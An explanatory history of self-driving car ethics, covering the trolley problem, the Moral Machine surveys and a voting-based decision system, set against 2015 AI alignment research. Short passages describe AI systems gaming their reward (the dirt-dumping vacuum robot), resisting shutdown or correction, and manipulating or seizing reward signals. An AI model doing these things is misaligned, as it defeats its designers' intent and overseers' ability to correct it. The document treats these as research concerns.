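# Self-driving car ethics and AI alignment research: what they shared and where they parted

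## Cars, trolleys and AI safety up to 2015

Between about 2015 and 2020, the best-known question about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) was whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid a crash. The question comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which someone must choose between letting several people die and acting so that fewer die. The version with a self-driving car is called the driverless dilemma. Millions of people encountered it through the Moral Machine, an online survey that opened in 2016.

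In the same years, other researchers were working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, especially when the system is very capable. The two groups started from different worries, though both seemed to want machines that act on human values, and they shared some funders and a few people. The difference was already visible in a 2015 document that put both on one research agenda.

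### The tram driver and the bystander

The trolley problem came out of an argument about abortion, which Britain legalised in 1967 (Edmonds, 2025, *Thought experiment 10*). That year the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot published *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), an essay on a principle that Catholic writers used in that argument. The principle holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm.

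Foot tested the doctrine on a pair of cases. In the first, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it from one narrow track to another, and five men are working on one track and one man on the other. In both cases, one death would save five people, yet most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. Foot wanted to explain why people judge the cases differently, and did not treat the driver's choice as the hard part.

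The doctrine of double effect offers one answer, since the driver only foresees a death, while the judge needs one to achieve his aim. Foot had once found arguments of this kind conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred a different account. People have negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to bring aid, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to bring aid, which the tram case does not justify.

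Foot also noticed how artificial her example was. In real life, she wrote, the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. She set the uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death differs morally from foreseeing one when the odds are the same, and because some outcomes in medicine really are certain. Fixing the outcomes helped her isolate a principle, but it is less obviously a good way to think about traffic.

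Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the problem and devised the variants that most people now know. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) includes a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. Everybody she asked said that the surgeon may not do this. Foot's account can explain that answer, because a surgeon who refuses only lets five people die, whereas a driver who fails to turn the trolley kills five. Thomson then described a trolley case, Bystander at the Switch, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. Throwing the switch would kill one man, while doing nothing would only let five die. On the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw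 the switch. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw it, and concluded that the principle was false.

Thomson's loop variant tests another explanation, that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses a person as a means. The side track curves back to join the main one, and only the body of the single workman, who is fat, keeps the trolley from coming round to hit the five. The bystander needs him just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, so she gave up the explanation. In Fat Man, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and again everybody she asked said no to pushing him. She proposed that a person may redirect a threat from many people to fewer, provided that the means do not themselves infringe anybody's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights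 even if he lands unhurt.

Thomson admitted that it was unclear to her why morality should contain such an exemption. By 2008, as the philosopher Kamm (2024) recounts, she had come to think that the distinction between killing and letting die might eliminate the problem after all. Four decades of argument had given philosophers many verdicts on cases but no agreed rule that produces them, which made their work a poor basis for writing software.

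### Why the case seemed to fit cars

In 2010 Google announced that it had been testing seven self-driving cars on public roads. Two years later the psychologist Gary Marcus asked readers of *The New Yorker* to picture such a car on a bridge, with a school bus in its path. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, treated the scenario as an engineering problem in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). In his version, the bus veers into the car's lane and the car has three options. It can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe one-vehicle crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate two-vehicle crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but causes a severe two-vehicle crash if, as is much more likely, the bus does not.

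Goodall wrote down what he called a primitive form of the function that the software would have to optimise:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X stands for the possible outcomes of one path, P(x|X) for the probability of a particular outcome if the car takes that path, and s(x) for how bad that outcome is. For each path, the software multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, the severe one-vehicle crash scores 10, the moderate two-vehicle crash 8 and the severe two-vehicle crash 20, and the bus has a one in ten chance of correcting. The totals are 10 for leaving the bridge, 8 for the head-on crash and 18 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. If the head-on crash scores 12 instead of 8 because the bus is full of children, the car drives off the bridge, even though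 the probabilities are the same. Goodall judged the probabilities harder technically and the severity function harder morally.

The trolley problem looked apt because of when the decision about a crash is made. A human driver decides how to crash in the moment, with little forethought and under great stress. Goodall pointed out that a self-driving car's response follows from logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. Someone therefore has to answer calmly and in advance a question that used to arise only in a panic, which is how moral philosophers approach the trolley problem. The analogy is good, but it assumes that the programmers can foresee the situation and that the car will recognise it.

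Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of engineering, published the tunnel problem in 2014. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He argued mainly that designers who decide alone are making a moral choice about the end of somebody else's life while treating it as a technical detail. When the Open Roboethics initiative polled readers of a robotics website on the case, 64 per cent said that the car should go straight on and kill the child. On the second question, 44 per cent said the passenger should decide, 33 per cent said lawmakers and only 12 per cent said the designer or manufacturer. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of what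 the wider public thinks.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who wrote about crash choices for *Wired* in the same year, also raised less dramatic cases, two of which Goodall (2014) reports in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. In the first, a fallen branch blocks the lane. A sensible person would cross the double yellow line to get round it, but a car that follows the letter of the law would sit and wait. In the second, self-driving cars reduce road deaths overall but more cyclists die than before, and it is not clear that the public would, or should, accept that trade-off.

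These cases are closer than the tunnel to Goodall's own argument. He thought the trolley problem "highly unrealistic" as a picture of driving because it contains a single decision with known consequences, while in real driving the outcomes and even the car's surroundings are uncertain. He argued that moral choices are present wherever there is risk, even if a car never has to choose between five pedestrians and one. A car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist room has moved some danger from one person to another. Software that minimises total damage would, given the choice, steer into the car with the better safety rating, or into the motorcyclist who wears a helmet, and so penalise people for being careful.

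Goodall thought the strongest objection to his subject was that any delay to self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. Part of his reply concerned reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails at its task under real conditions. The debate about whom a car should hit was well under way, but nobody could yet show that the cars were safer than people. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had calculated how far a car would have to drive without crashing to show it. American vehicles crashed about once every 160,000 miles. A self-driving car that was only as safe would have a probability of e^(−m/160,000) of covering m miles without a crash. This falls below 1 per cent when m reaches about 4.6 times the average distance between crashes, which is some 725,000 miles on the unrounded figures. For fatal crashes, the distance is 300 million miles. By April 2013 Google's cars had covered 435,000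 miles, with test drivers ready to intervene.

Goodall looked for help in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines reach morally acceptable decisions. The field was young and its programs were small. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of an action's effects, all of which the user had to estimate. MedEthEx learned how to weigh medical duties against each other from cases that experts had judged. Developers funded by the US Army built the Metric of Evil, which added up the harms of a battlefield action, and adjusted its weights until its output matched an expert panel's ratings of test cases. Much of this early software fits the "standard view of machine ethics", which *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, a 2023 critique, describes as the belief that acceptable behaviour in machines comes from simulating human moral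 reasoning.

### What worried AI safety researchers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and would not necessarily have humane goals. He also argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, so people might get no chance to correct a mistake in the goal they had given it.

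The mistake can be an ordinary one. Many AI systems learn or plan with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour and so defines what it optimises. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each bit of dirt it collects. If the robot can empty its own container, its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designers wanted a clean floor but rewarded collecting dirt. This is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but safety researchers were thinking about the same error in a system capable enough to prevent anyone from switching it off.

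The driverless dilemma rests on a different assumption, that the car will do what its programmers tell it. The question is then what they should tell it.

### The 2015 research priorities

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". It collected more than 8,000 signatures. The letter was based on a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015), drafts of which had circulated among participants in a conference that year. It was written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. The document divides the research into short-term and long-term priorities,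 and discusses self-driving cars only under the short-term ones.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" first discusses self-driving cars under law. According to the paper, if they halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The legal question is what framework would let the public have the safety benefit anyway. The next item, "Machine ethics", consists of three questions: how a vehicle should weigh a slight chance of hurting someone against an expensive and almost certain material loss, how experts in law, ethics and policy should involve the public in such decisions, and whether there should be national standards for them. This trade-off between risk and money is much closer to Goodall's risk allocation than to Millar's tunnel, and the item mentions no trolley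 or choice between victims.

The remaining mentions of cars are in the technical part, where Russell and colleagues distinguished four ways to make a system robust. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and they named self-driving cars as a safety-critical system for which such proof would be desirable. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its requirements does not still behave badly, like the vacuum cleaner. They observed that a full ethical theory might take too long to compute in an emergency, so designers would need simplified rules, "for example, to govern a self-driving car's decisions in critical situations". Writing those rules would take both ethicists and computer scientists. This is the only passage in the document that comes close to the driverless dilemma. Security covers deliberate attacks, and they gave no car example for it.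 Control means keeping meaningful human authority over a running system. They called automated vehicles a test-bed for it, because engineers have to design the moment when the software hands the driving back to a person.

The long-term half of the paper uses the same four headings, but nearly everything under them is different. It considers the possibility that researchers might build systems that learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The paper does not claim that this is likely. It argues that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify some research, as the chance of a house fire justifies insurance. Verification must cover systems that rewrite themselves, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle because it limits what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. Security includes building "containers" for an AI system that might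 behave badly. Control means designing what the paper calls corrigible systems, which do not try to avoid being shut down or repurposed. A system that selects the actions best suited to its task will otherwise tend to avoid both, since either would stop it from finishing.

The paper's discussion of validity linked the two halves directly. According to the paper, for systems that act powerfully across many domains, spelling out human preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical". It gave the example of turning an entire body of law into a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes for a machine to maximise. Even a literal translation was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly, because legislators write for people who already share the background values and will apply the text sensibly. If a system is instead trained by reward, it may learn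 to manipulate or seize the reward signal once it is sophisticated enough. The paper therefore pointed to methods for a machine to acquire values while running, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve.

In 2015, the authors put rules for a car in an emergency and the values of a superhuman machine under one heading, as the near and far ends of a single problem. They accepted explicit moral rules for the car but doubted that such rules would work for the superhuman machine. They did not treat the two concerns as rivals; the split between near-term and long-term concerns came later. They also did not suggest that working on the car's rules would teach anyone how to align the more powerful system.

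### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk responded to the letter by pledging $10 million for research. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute's later page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the total as $6.5 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000.

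The list of winners reflects the breadth of the research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes several projects that are recognisably about alignment. Russell and Owain Evans each proposed to infer human preferences from behaviour. Paul Christiano proposed to have systems act as a human operator would have wanted without asking the operator every time. Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed mathematical models of agents that do not resist correction. The largest award for which the page gives a figure, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy.

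Self-driving cars appear throughout the list, mostly as examples of systems that must work reliably. Stefano Ermon wanted guarantees on how well a car estimates the chance that a pedestrian will cross. Percy Liang worried about a driving system that works in most conditions but fails during a natural disaster. Peter Asaro addressed liability. Fewer projects dealt with machine ethics. Daniel Weld proposed a way to specify social norms that a planning system would not knowingly violate, and Wendell Wallach received $180,000 for workshops to bring scattered researchers together. The other two machine-ethics grants have the closest ties to the driverless dilemma and, later, to voting methods.

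One grant, of $200,000, went to Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, for "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". His premise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, was that AI systems judge actions by their consequences alone, while people also care about rights, roles, promises and motives. The team would ask people for moral judgments, use machine learning to find the features that drive those judgments, and use game theory and social choice theory to weigh features that conflict. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, but Conitzer's abstract proposed using it to combine moral considerations instead.

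An early test used recommender systems, the kind of software that predicts which films a customer will like, to predict how wrong people would rate an act on a five-point scale. The best version was right 55 per cent of the time. The team compared this with random guessing, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. That is a weak baseline, because a program that always gave the most common rating would normally beat it too.

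The institute presented the project to the public through cars. Future of Life Institute's *The Evolution of AI* (2016), an article first published on the website Futurism, opens with a child on a bicycle who swerves in front of a self-driving car. Conitzer gave the "standard example" of a car that must either hit the vehicle ahead or veer towards pedestrians. He liked it because progress on it did not require superintelligence, a threat he considered remote. He also noted that the same survey a hundred years earlier would have produced far more racist and sexist answers, so a machine trained by his method on today's judgments might preserve faults that people cannot yet see. His project later produced papers on moral decision-making in 2017 and kidney exchange in 2018, which Bass Connections lists in *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*.

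Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, received $275,000 to study how groups of people and machines could decide together within ethical limits. Together the two awards made up about 7 per cent of the money. Her abstract, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, proposed to replace ordinary preference aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, values, ethical principles and safety constraints, so that a group could not outvote a safety rule. One of her partners was Joshua Greene, the Harvard psychologist whose 2001 brain-imaging study had made trolley cases a standard tool of moral psychology. Greene's "Our driverless dilemma", published in *Science* in 2016, is the first publication on the grant's list, so money for keeping AI beneficial partly paid for it. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered the article, which was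 one of those that made the dilemma famous.

Ideas also moved in the other direction. In 2016 Rossi spoke about moral preferences at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people were mainly concerned with superhuman AI. She records the talk in her slides *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017). In them, she names self-driving cars and crowd-sourced navigation as the project's two scenarios and calls for principles "close to implementation level, rather than philosophical" that manufacturers could adopt. For a central system that controls many cars, she specifies "Game theory rather than voting theory".

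## The surveys that made the dilemma famous, 2016 to 2018

The poll on Millar's tunnel had asked readers of one website about a single case. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran controlled surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published on 23 June 2016. Jean-François Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics, Azim Shariff was a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and Iyad Rahwan worked at the MIT Media Lab. They accepted that a car might hardly ever face such a choice, but they expected the emotional force of these cases to give them wide exposure and disproportionate weight in decisions about self-driving cars. A website that opened the day the paper was published helped to bring this about.

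### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues ran the six surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in all. They recruited participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scene, typically a tenth of the sample.

In the first survey (182 people), 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how a car should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), and the median answer was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number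 saved. In the third (259 people), some participants had to imagine a family member in the car beside them. This lowered their approval of the sacrifice, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

The third survey also asked people how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale that ran to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative. The fourth survey (267 people) found the same gap by another method. Participants divided 100 points among several crash algorithms, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and then by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use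 in other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying.

Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. Most participants agreed that cars which minimise deaths would be best for everyone, but each participant would be safer in a car that put its passengers first. If both kinds were on sale, few people would choose the car that minimises deaths, and most cars on the road would put their passengers first. They compared the dilemma to childhood vaccination, where some parents refuse because of a small risk to their own child and so raise the risk to other children. Governments often deal with such problems by making cooperation compulsory.

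The last two surveys tested whether legal enforcement would work. In the fifth (376 people), participants thought the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70. Yet average support for enforcing it by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when an algorithm could save ten people. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. A law that made cars minimise deaths could therefore delay the switch to self-driving cars, and the researchers warned that this delay might cause more deaths than the law prevented.

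That warning depends on what people said they would do about a product they couldn't yet buy, minutes after reading a scenario in which they died in it. An actual buyer might never think about the crash settings. The paper cautioned that the gap reflected public feeling when the issue was very new and might not last.

### A survey made to be shared

The three authors had the idea for a follow-up study in a bakery near MIT, six months before their *Science* paper came out. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the Media Lab turned the idea into the Moral Machine. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, they recall modelling the site on personality quizzes and designing it to encourage sharing. It went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion to the paper and crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza had to fly to a conference in Chicago that day, so they repaired the site from a taxi and a hotel lobby after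 landing.

The biggest wave of visitors came in early October, when Reddit users twice voted the Moral Machine onto the front page. Others came through foreign news coverage and online video. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* names the prominent YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye among those who spread the site. The format suited video because players would announce a rule, such as protecting the most people, and grow visibly more uncomfortable as later scenarios challenged it. The site was also popular on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK, and the team translated it into nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017.

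In his master's thesis, *Moral Machine* (2017), Awad counted 30 million decisions and more than 3 million visitors by May of that year. The data behind the later paper in *Nature* run to 20 December 2017 and contain 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million respondents in 233 countries and territories. These are the firmest figures for the dilemma's public reach, because each decision records someone working through a case.

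Evidence of its reach beyond the site is weaker. Rahwan's project page, *Moral Machine*, lists 33 items of coverage for the *Science* paper alone, including pieces in the *New York Times* and *El País*, but the project selected these itself, and the list doesn't show how many people read them. In NC State's interview *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), researchers who had analysed news coverage reported a sharp rise in articles on AI ethics. Their count covers the whole subject, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to self-driving cars and trolley problems.

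*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 238 academic articles on the ethics of self-driving cars and found that more than half mentioned the trolley problem, some of them to complain about it. The Moral Machine's developers had met complaints from the start, including a machine learning researcher's remark that the trolley problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys". *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) said the dilemma had become the "poster child" of debates about AI ethics, and that people endlessly asked computer scientists about it, even those whose work had nothing to do with it.

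### How the site built a dilemma

In every scenario on the site, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The user sees two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves, and clicks on the outcome they think is better. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The twenty possible characters include a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

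*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, studied nine factors. Six describe the victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

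A session has 13 scenarios, two for each of the six victim factors and one that is entirely random. In a gender scenario, the software draws up to five female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side, so a female athlete faces a male athlete. In a scenario about numbers, it puts the same characters on both sides and then adds one to four more to one side. It also randomly sets three situational factors in each scenario: which group dies if the car stays on course (two options), whether each group is in the car or on the crossing (three), and how the crossing signals are set (three). These options give 18 versions of each scenario. The six victim factors allow 1,421,927 combinations of characters, so there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, and a user is very unlikely to see the same one twice. Researchers later found the format easy to use with language models.

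The designers left out any option to slow down and stop safely because they wanted users to face a hard choice. At the end of a session, the site showed users which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most, compared their priorities with other people's, and let them share the result. From October 2016 it also included an optional questionnaire about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

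### From clicks to an average effect

One click says little by itself. If a user spares a girl who is crossing on green and kills an old woman who is crossing on red, the reason might be age or the law. To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method from market research and political science, and calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each one. The AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when researchers change one of its features. On the Moral Machine, choosing an option means sparing a group. For age, the formula is:

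$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{t} \big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, t) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}, t)\big]\,P(t)$$

Here t is one combination of all the other features, and P(t) is the weight the researchers give it. For each combination, they take the share of young groups that users spared and subtract the share of old groups, then average these differences, weighted by P(t).

Suppose a small survey collects 200 answers. Each answer is a choice between a young group and an old group, and the only other feature is which group is in the car's path.

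1. In 100 of the answers, the young group is in the path, so the car must swerve to spare it. Users spare the young 70 times and the old 30 times, a difference of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.
2. In the other 100, the old group is in the path. Users spare the young 80 times and the old 20 times, a difference of 0.60.
3. The two situations count equally, so the AMCE of being young is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.50.

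The same answers give the effect of staying on course. Users let the car go straight 30 times in the first situation and 80 times in the second, or 110 times out of 200, and made it swerve the other 90 times. The AMCE of inaction is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Researchers can measure several preferences from one set of answers because the software assigns the features at random, so young groups are no more likely than old ones to be in the car's path.

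If the survey had collected 300 answers in the first situation and 100 in the second, pooling them would give 0.45, because the first situation would count three times as much. Researchers correct this by giving more weight to answers from the less common situation. The Moral Machine needed this correction because it showed scenarios without crossing signals more often than scenarios with them.

In the example, an AMCE of 0.50 means that users spared the young 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent. It is easy to misread an AMCE as the share of people who hold a view, but different mixes of views can produce the same figure. Three-quarters of users could always spare the young while the rest always spare the old, or half could always spare the young while the other half ignore age and split evenly.

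### What people chose

In the *Nature* paper, users spared the younger group about three times in four (an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, of 0.49). This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users also favoured people who crossed legally and people of higher status and, less strongly, fit people and women. The two weakest preferences were for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

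The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, or 53 per cent against 47. Much of the argument after Foot had been about whether killing is worse than letting die. The site's closest equivalent was the choice between swerving and staying on course, and that difference hardly affected people's decisions. Patrick Lin, who had written about crash dilemmas for *Wired*, told *Scientific American* that many moral philosophers draw a stronger line between action and inaction than the players did.

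Awad and colleagues also used the random scenarios to compare each character, when alone, with a single adult man or woman. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl and 0.16 lower for a cat. The criminal ranked below the dog and above the cat. Noah Goodall cited the preference for dogs over criminals as an example of the public making an unethical choice.

About 490,000 users completed the questionnaire, and none of the six personal characteristics reversed a preference. Men spared women more often than men, for example, and women did so more strongly. Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and calculated all nine AMCEs for each. They put the nine scores on a common scale, then repeatedly merged the countries or groups of countries whose scores were most alike. This produced three clusters:

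| Cluster | Main members | How its preferences differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger than the Eastern cluster on sparing the young, weaker than the Southern |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, the higher-status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

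The map has some odd groupings, such as Czechs with Latin Americans and Sri Lankans with western Europeans. The clusters usually share the same preferences and differ in how strong they are. Because the scores were put on a common scale, factors on which countries hardly differ in absolute terms influence the grouping as much as any other. The smallest national sample was 101 people, so if each of them played one session, that country's score for age would rest on about 200 answers.

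The researchers then compared the scores with other facts about each country. Players in countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Those in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and those in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives saved. Players' answers also tended to differ more from Americans' the further their country was from the United States on a general measure of culture, with a correlation of 0.49.

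### Who the players were

These 2.3 million people were not randomly sampled but chose to play after finding the site, often through a friend or a YouTuber. Among those who completed the questionnaire, about 70 per cent were male, most had been to college, and Scientific American gives the most common age as 18. A sample this large has very little random error, but its size does not correct the bias from self-selection.

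Awad and colleagues checked how much the imbalance mattered for the United States. They grouped American respondents by age, gender, income and education, and reweighted the groups to match census data. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The method assumes that a woman of 60 who plays the Moral Machine resembles the women of 60 who don't, which they acknowledged is a strong assumption. They didn't repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries.

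"The Moral Machine Experiment" offers some reassurance about its data by showing that national differences lined up with established measures of culture and wealth. That is reasonable evidence that the differences aren't just noise. It is weaker evidence about how strong each preference is in the general population, because a bias shared by young male internet users everywhere could shift every country's score and leave the pattern between countries intact. The paper cautions policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

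### When people could choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine's question also had a problem that a representative sample would not have fixed. Users had to choose between two groups, so nobody could say that a car should ignore age or gender. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, ran three studies to test what happens when people have that option. They published the studies in *Nature* as *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), a comment on the original paper.

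The first study surveyed 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. They answered direct questions about how cars should be programmed, rather than judging complex crash scenes. About half had only two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and a majority chose this on every question except whether to save more people or fewer. On gender, 87.7 per cent of those with two options saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those with three chose equal treatment. On age, about 80 per cent of those with three options chose equal treatment.

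The third option had the attraction of being the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray reworded it for their second study (843 Americans), so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In the third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9 per cent picked the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over the one that also considered who they were.

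Bigman and Gray illustrated their point with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that select victims by race.

In a reply printed alongside the comment in *Nature*, the Moral Machine team argued that much of the preference for equality came from the wording of the questions. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described, less appealingly, as one that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that the rewording in Bigman and Gray's second study had reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also argued that users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when they played,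 and that if millions had done so, the site would have found no preference on age.

The point about wording is fair, but most people still chose equality on gender, fitness and status after the change. The argument about ignoring age is weaker. An effect of 0.50 would appear if half the users ignored age and the other half always spared the young, as the invented example shows. The AMCE for age was 0.49, so as many as about half the users could have thought age should not count.

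The team had better evidence in some unpublished data. After playing, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not matter. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common positions favoured humans over pets, more lives, younger lives and lawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was the midpoint. The only clear mismatch was on social status, where users had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenarios but mostly indicated on the slider that status should not count. Each slider started at the site's estimate of the user's preference rather than at the midpoint, which may have kept some answers close to the original choices.

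Together, the results from the two methods firmly support saving more lives and give little support for deciding by gender, fitness or status. The question of age remains unsettled. The Moral Machine's users favoured the young even on the sliders, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age. The two studies also surveyed different groups of people and asked them different questions.

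None of this evidence concerns the decisions a car makes all day. The scenarios assume the car knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die, which Awad and colleagues called technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In their 2020 article, they put invented numbers on the kind of trade-off between road users that Lin and Goodall had raised. In their example, ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would cut the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would save 80 lives, and the survey answers don't show which is fairer. Awad and colleagues wrote that the answers alone were not enough to guide the programming of cars, though by then some of the team had already helped to build a voting system based on those answers.

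## From survey answers to a decision rule, 2017 to 2023

The Moral Machine's developers built the site to learn how people judge crashes. Three of them then joined computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to turn the answers into something a car could use. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to do without agreed moral principles and to aggregate people's opinions instead, much as an election does. Their method has four steps:

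1. Ask many people for pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one of two options is better. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 of these from 1,303,778 people, whom the researchers called voters.
2. Use each voter's comparisons to fit a model of that person's preferences, which can then predict choices between outcomes the person never saw.
3. Combine the 1.3 million models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to pick the winner.

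Only the fourth step happens in the car. Noothigattu and colleagues meant it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

### A model of each voter

The researchers described each outcome by 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each character type and one gives the total. The other two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. To get from these numbers to a choice, Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which goes back to a 1927 article on how people compare things:

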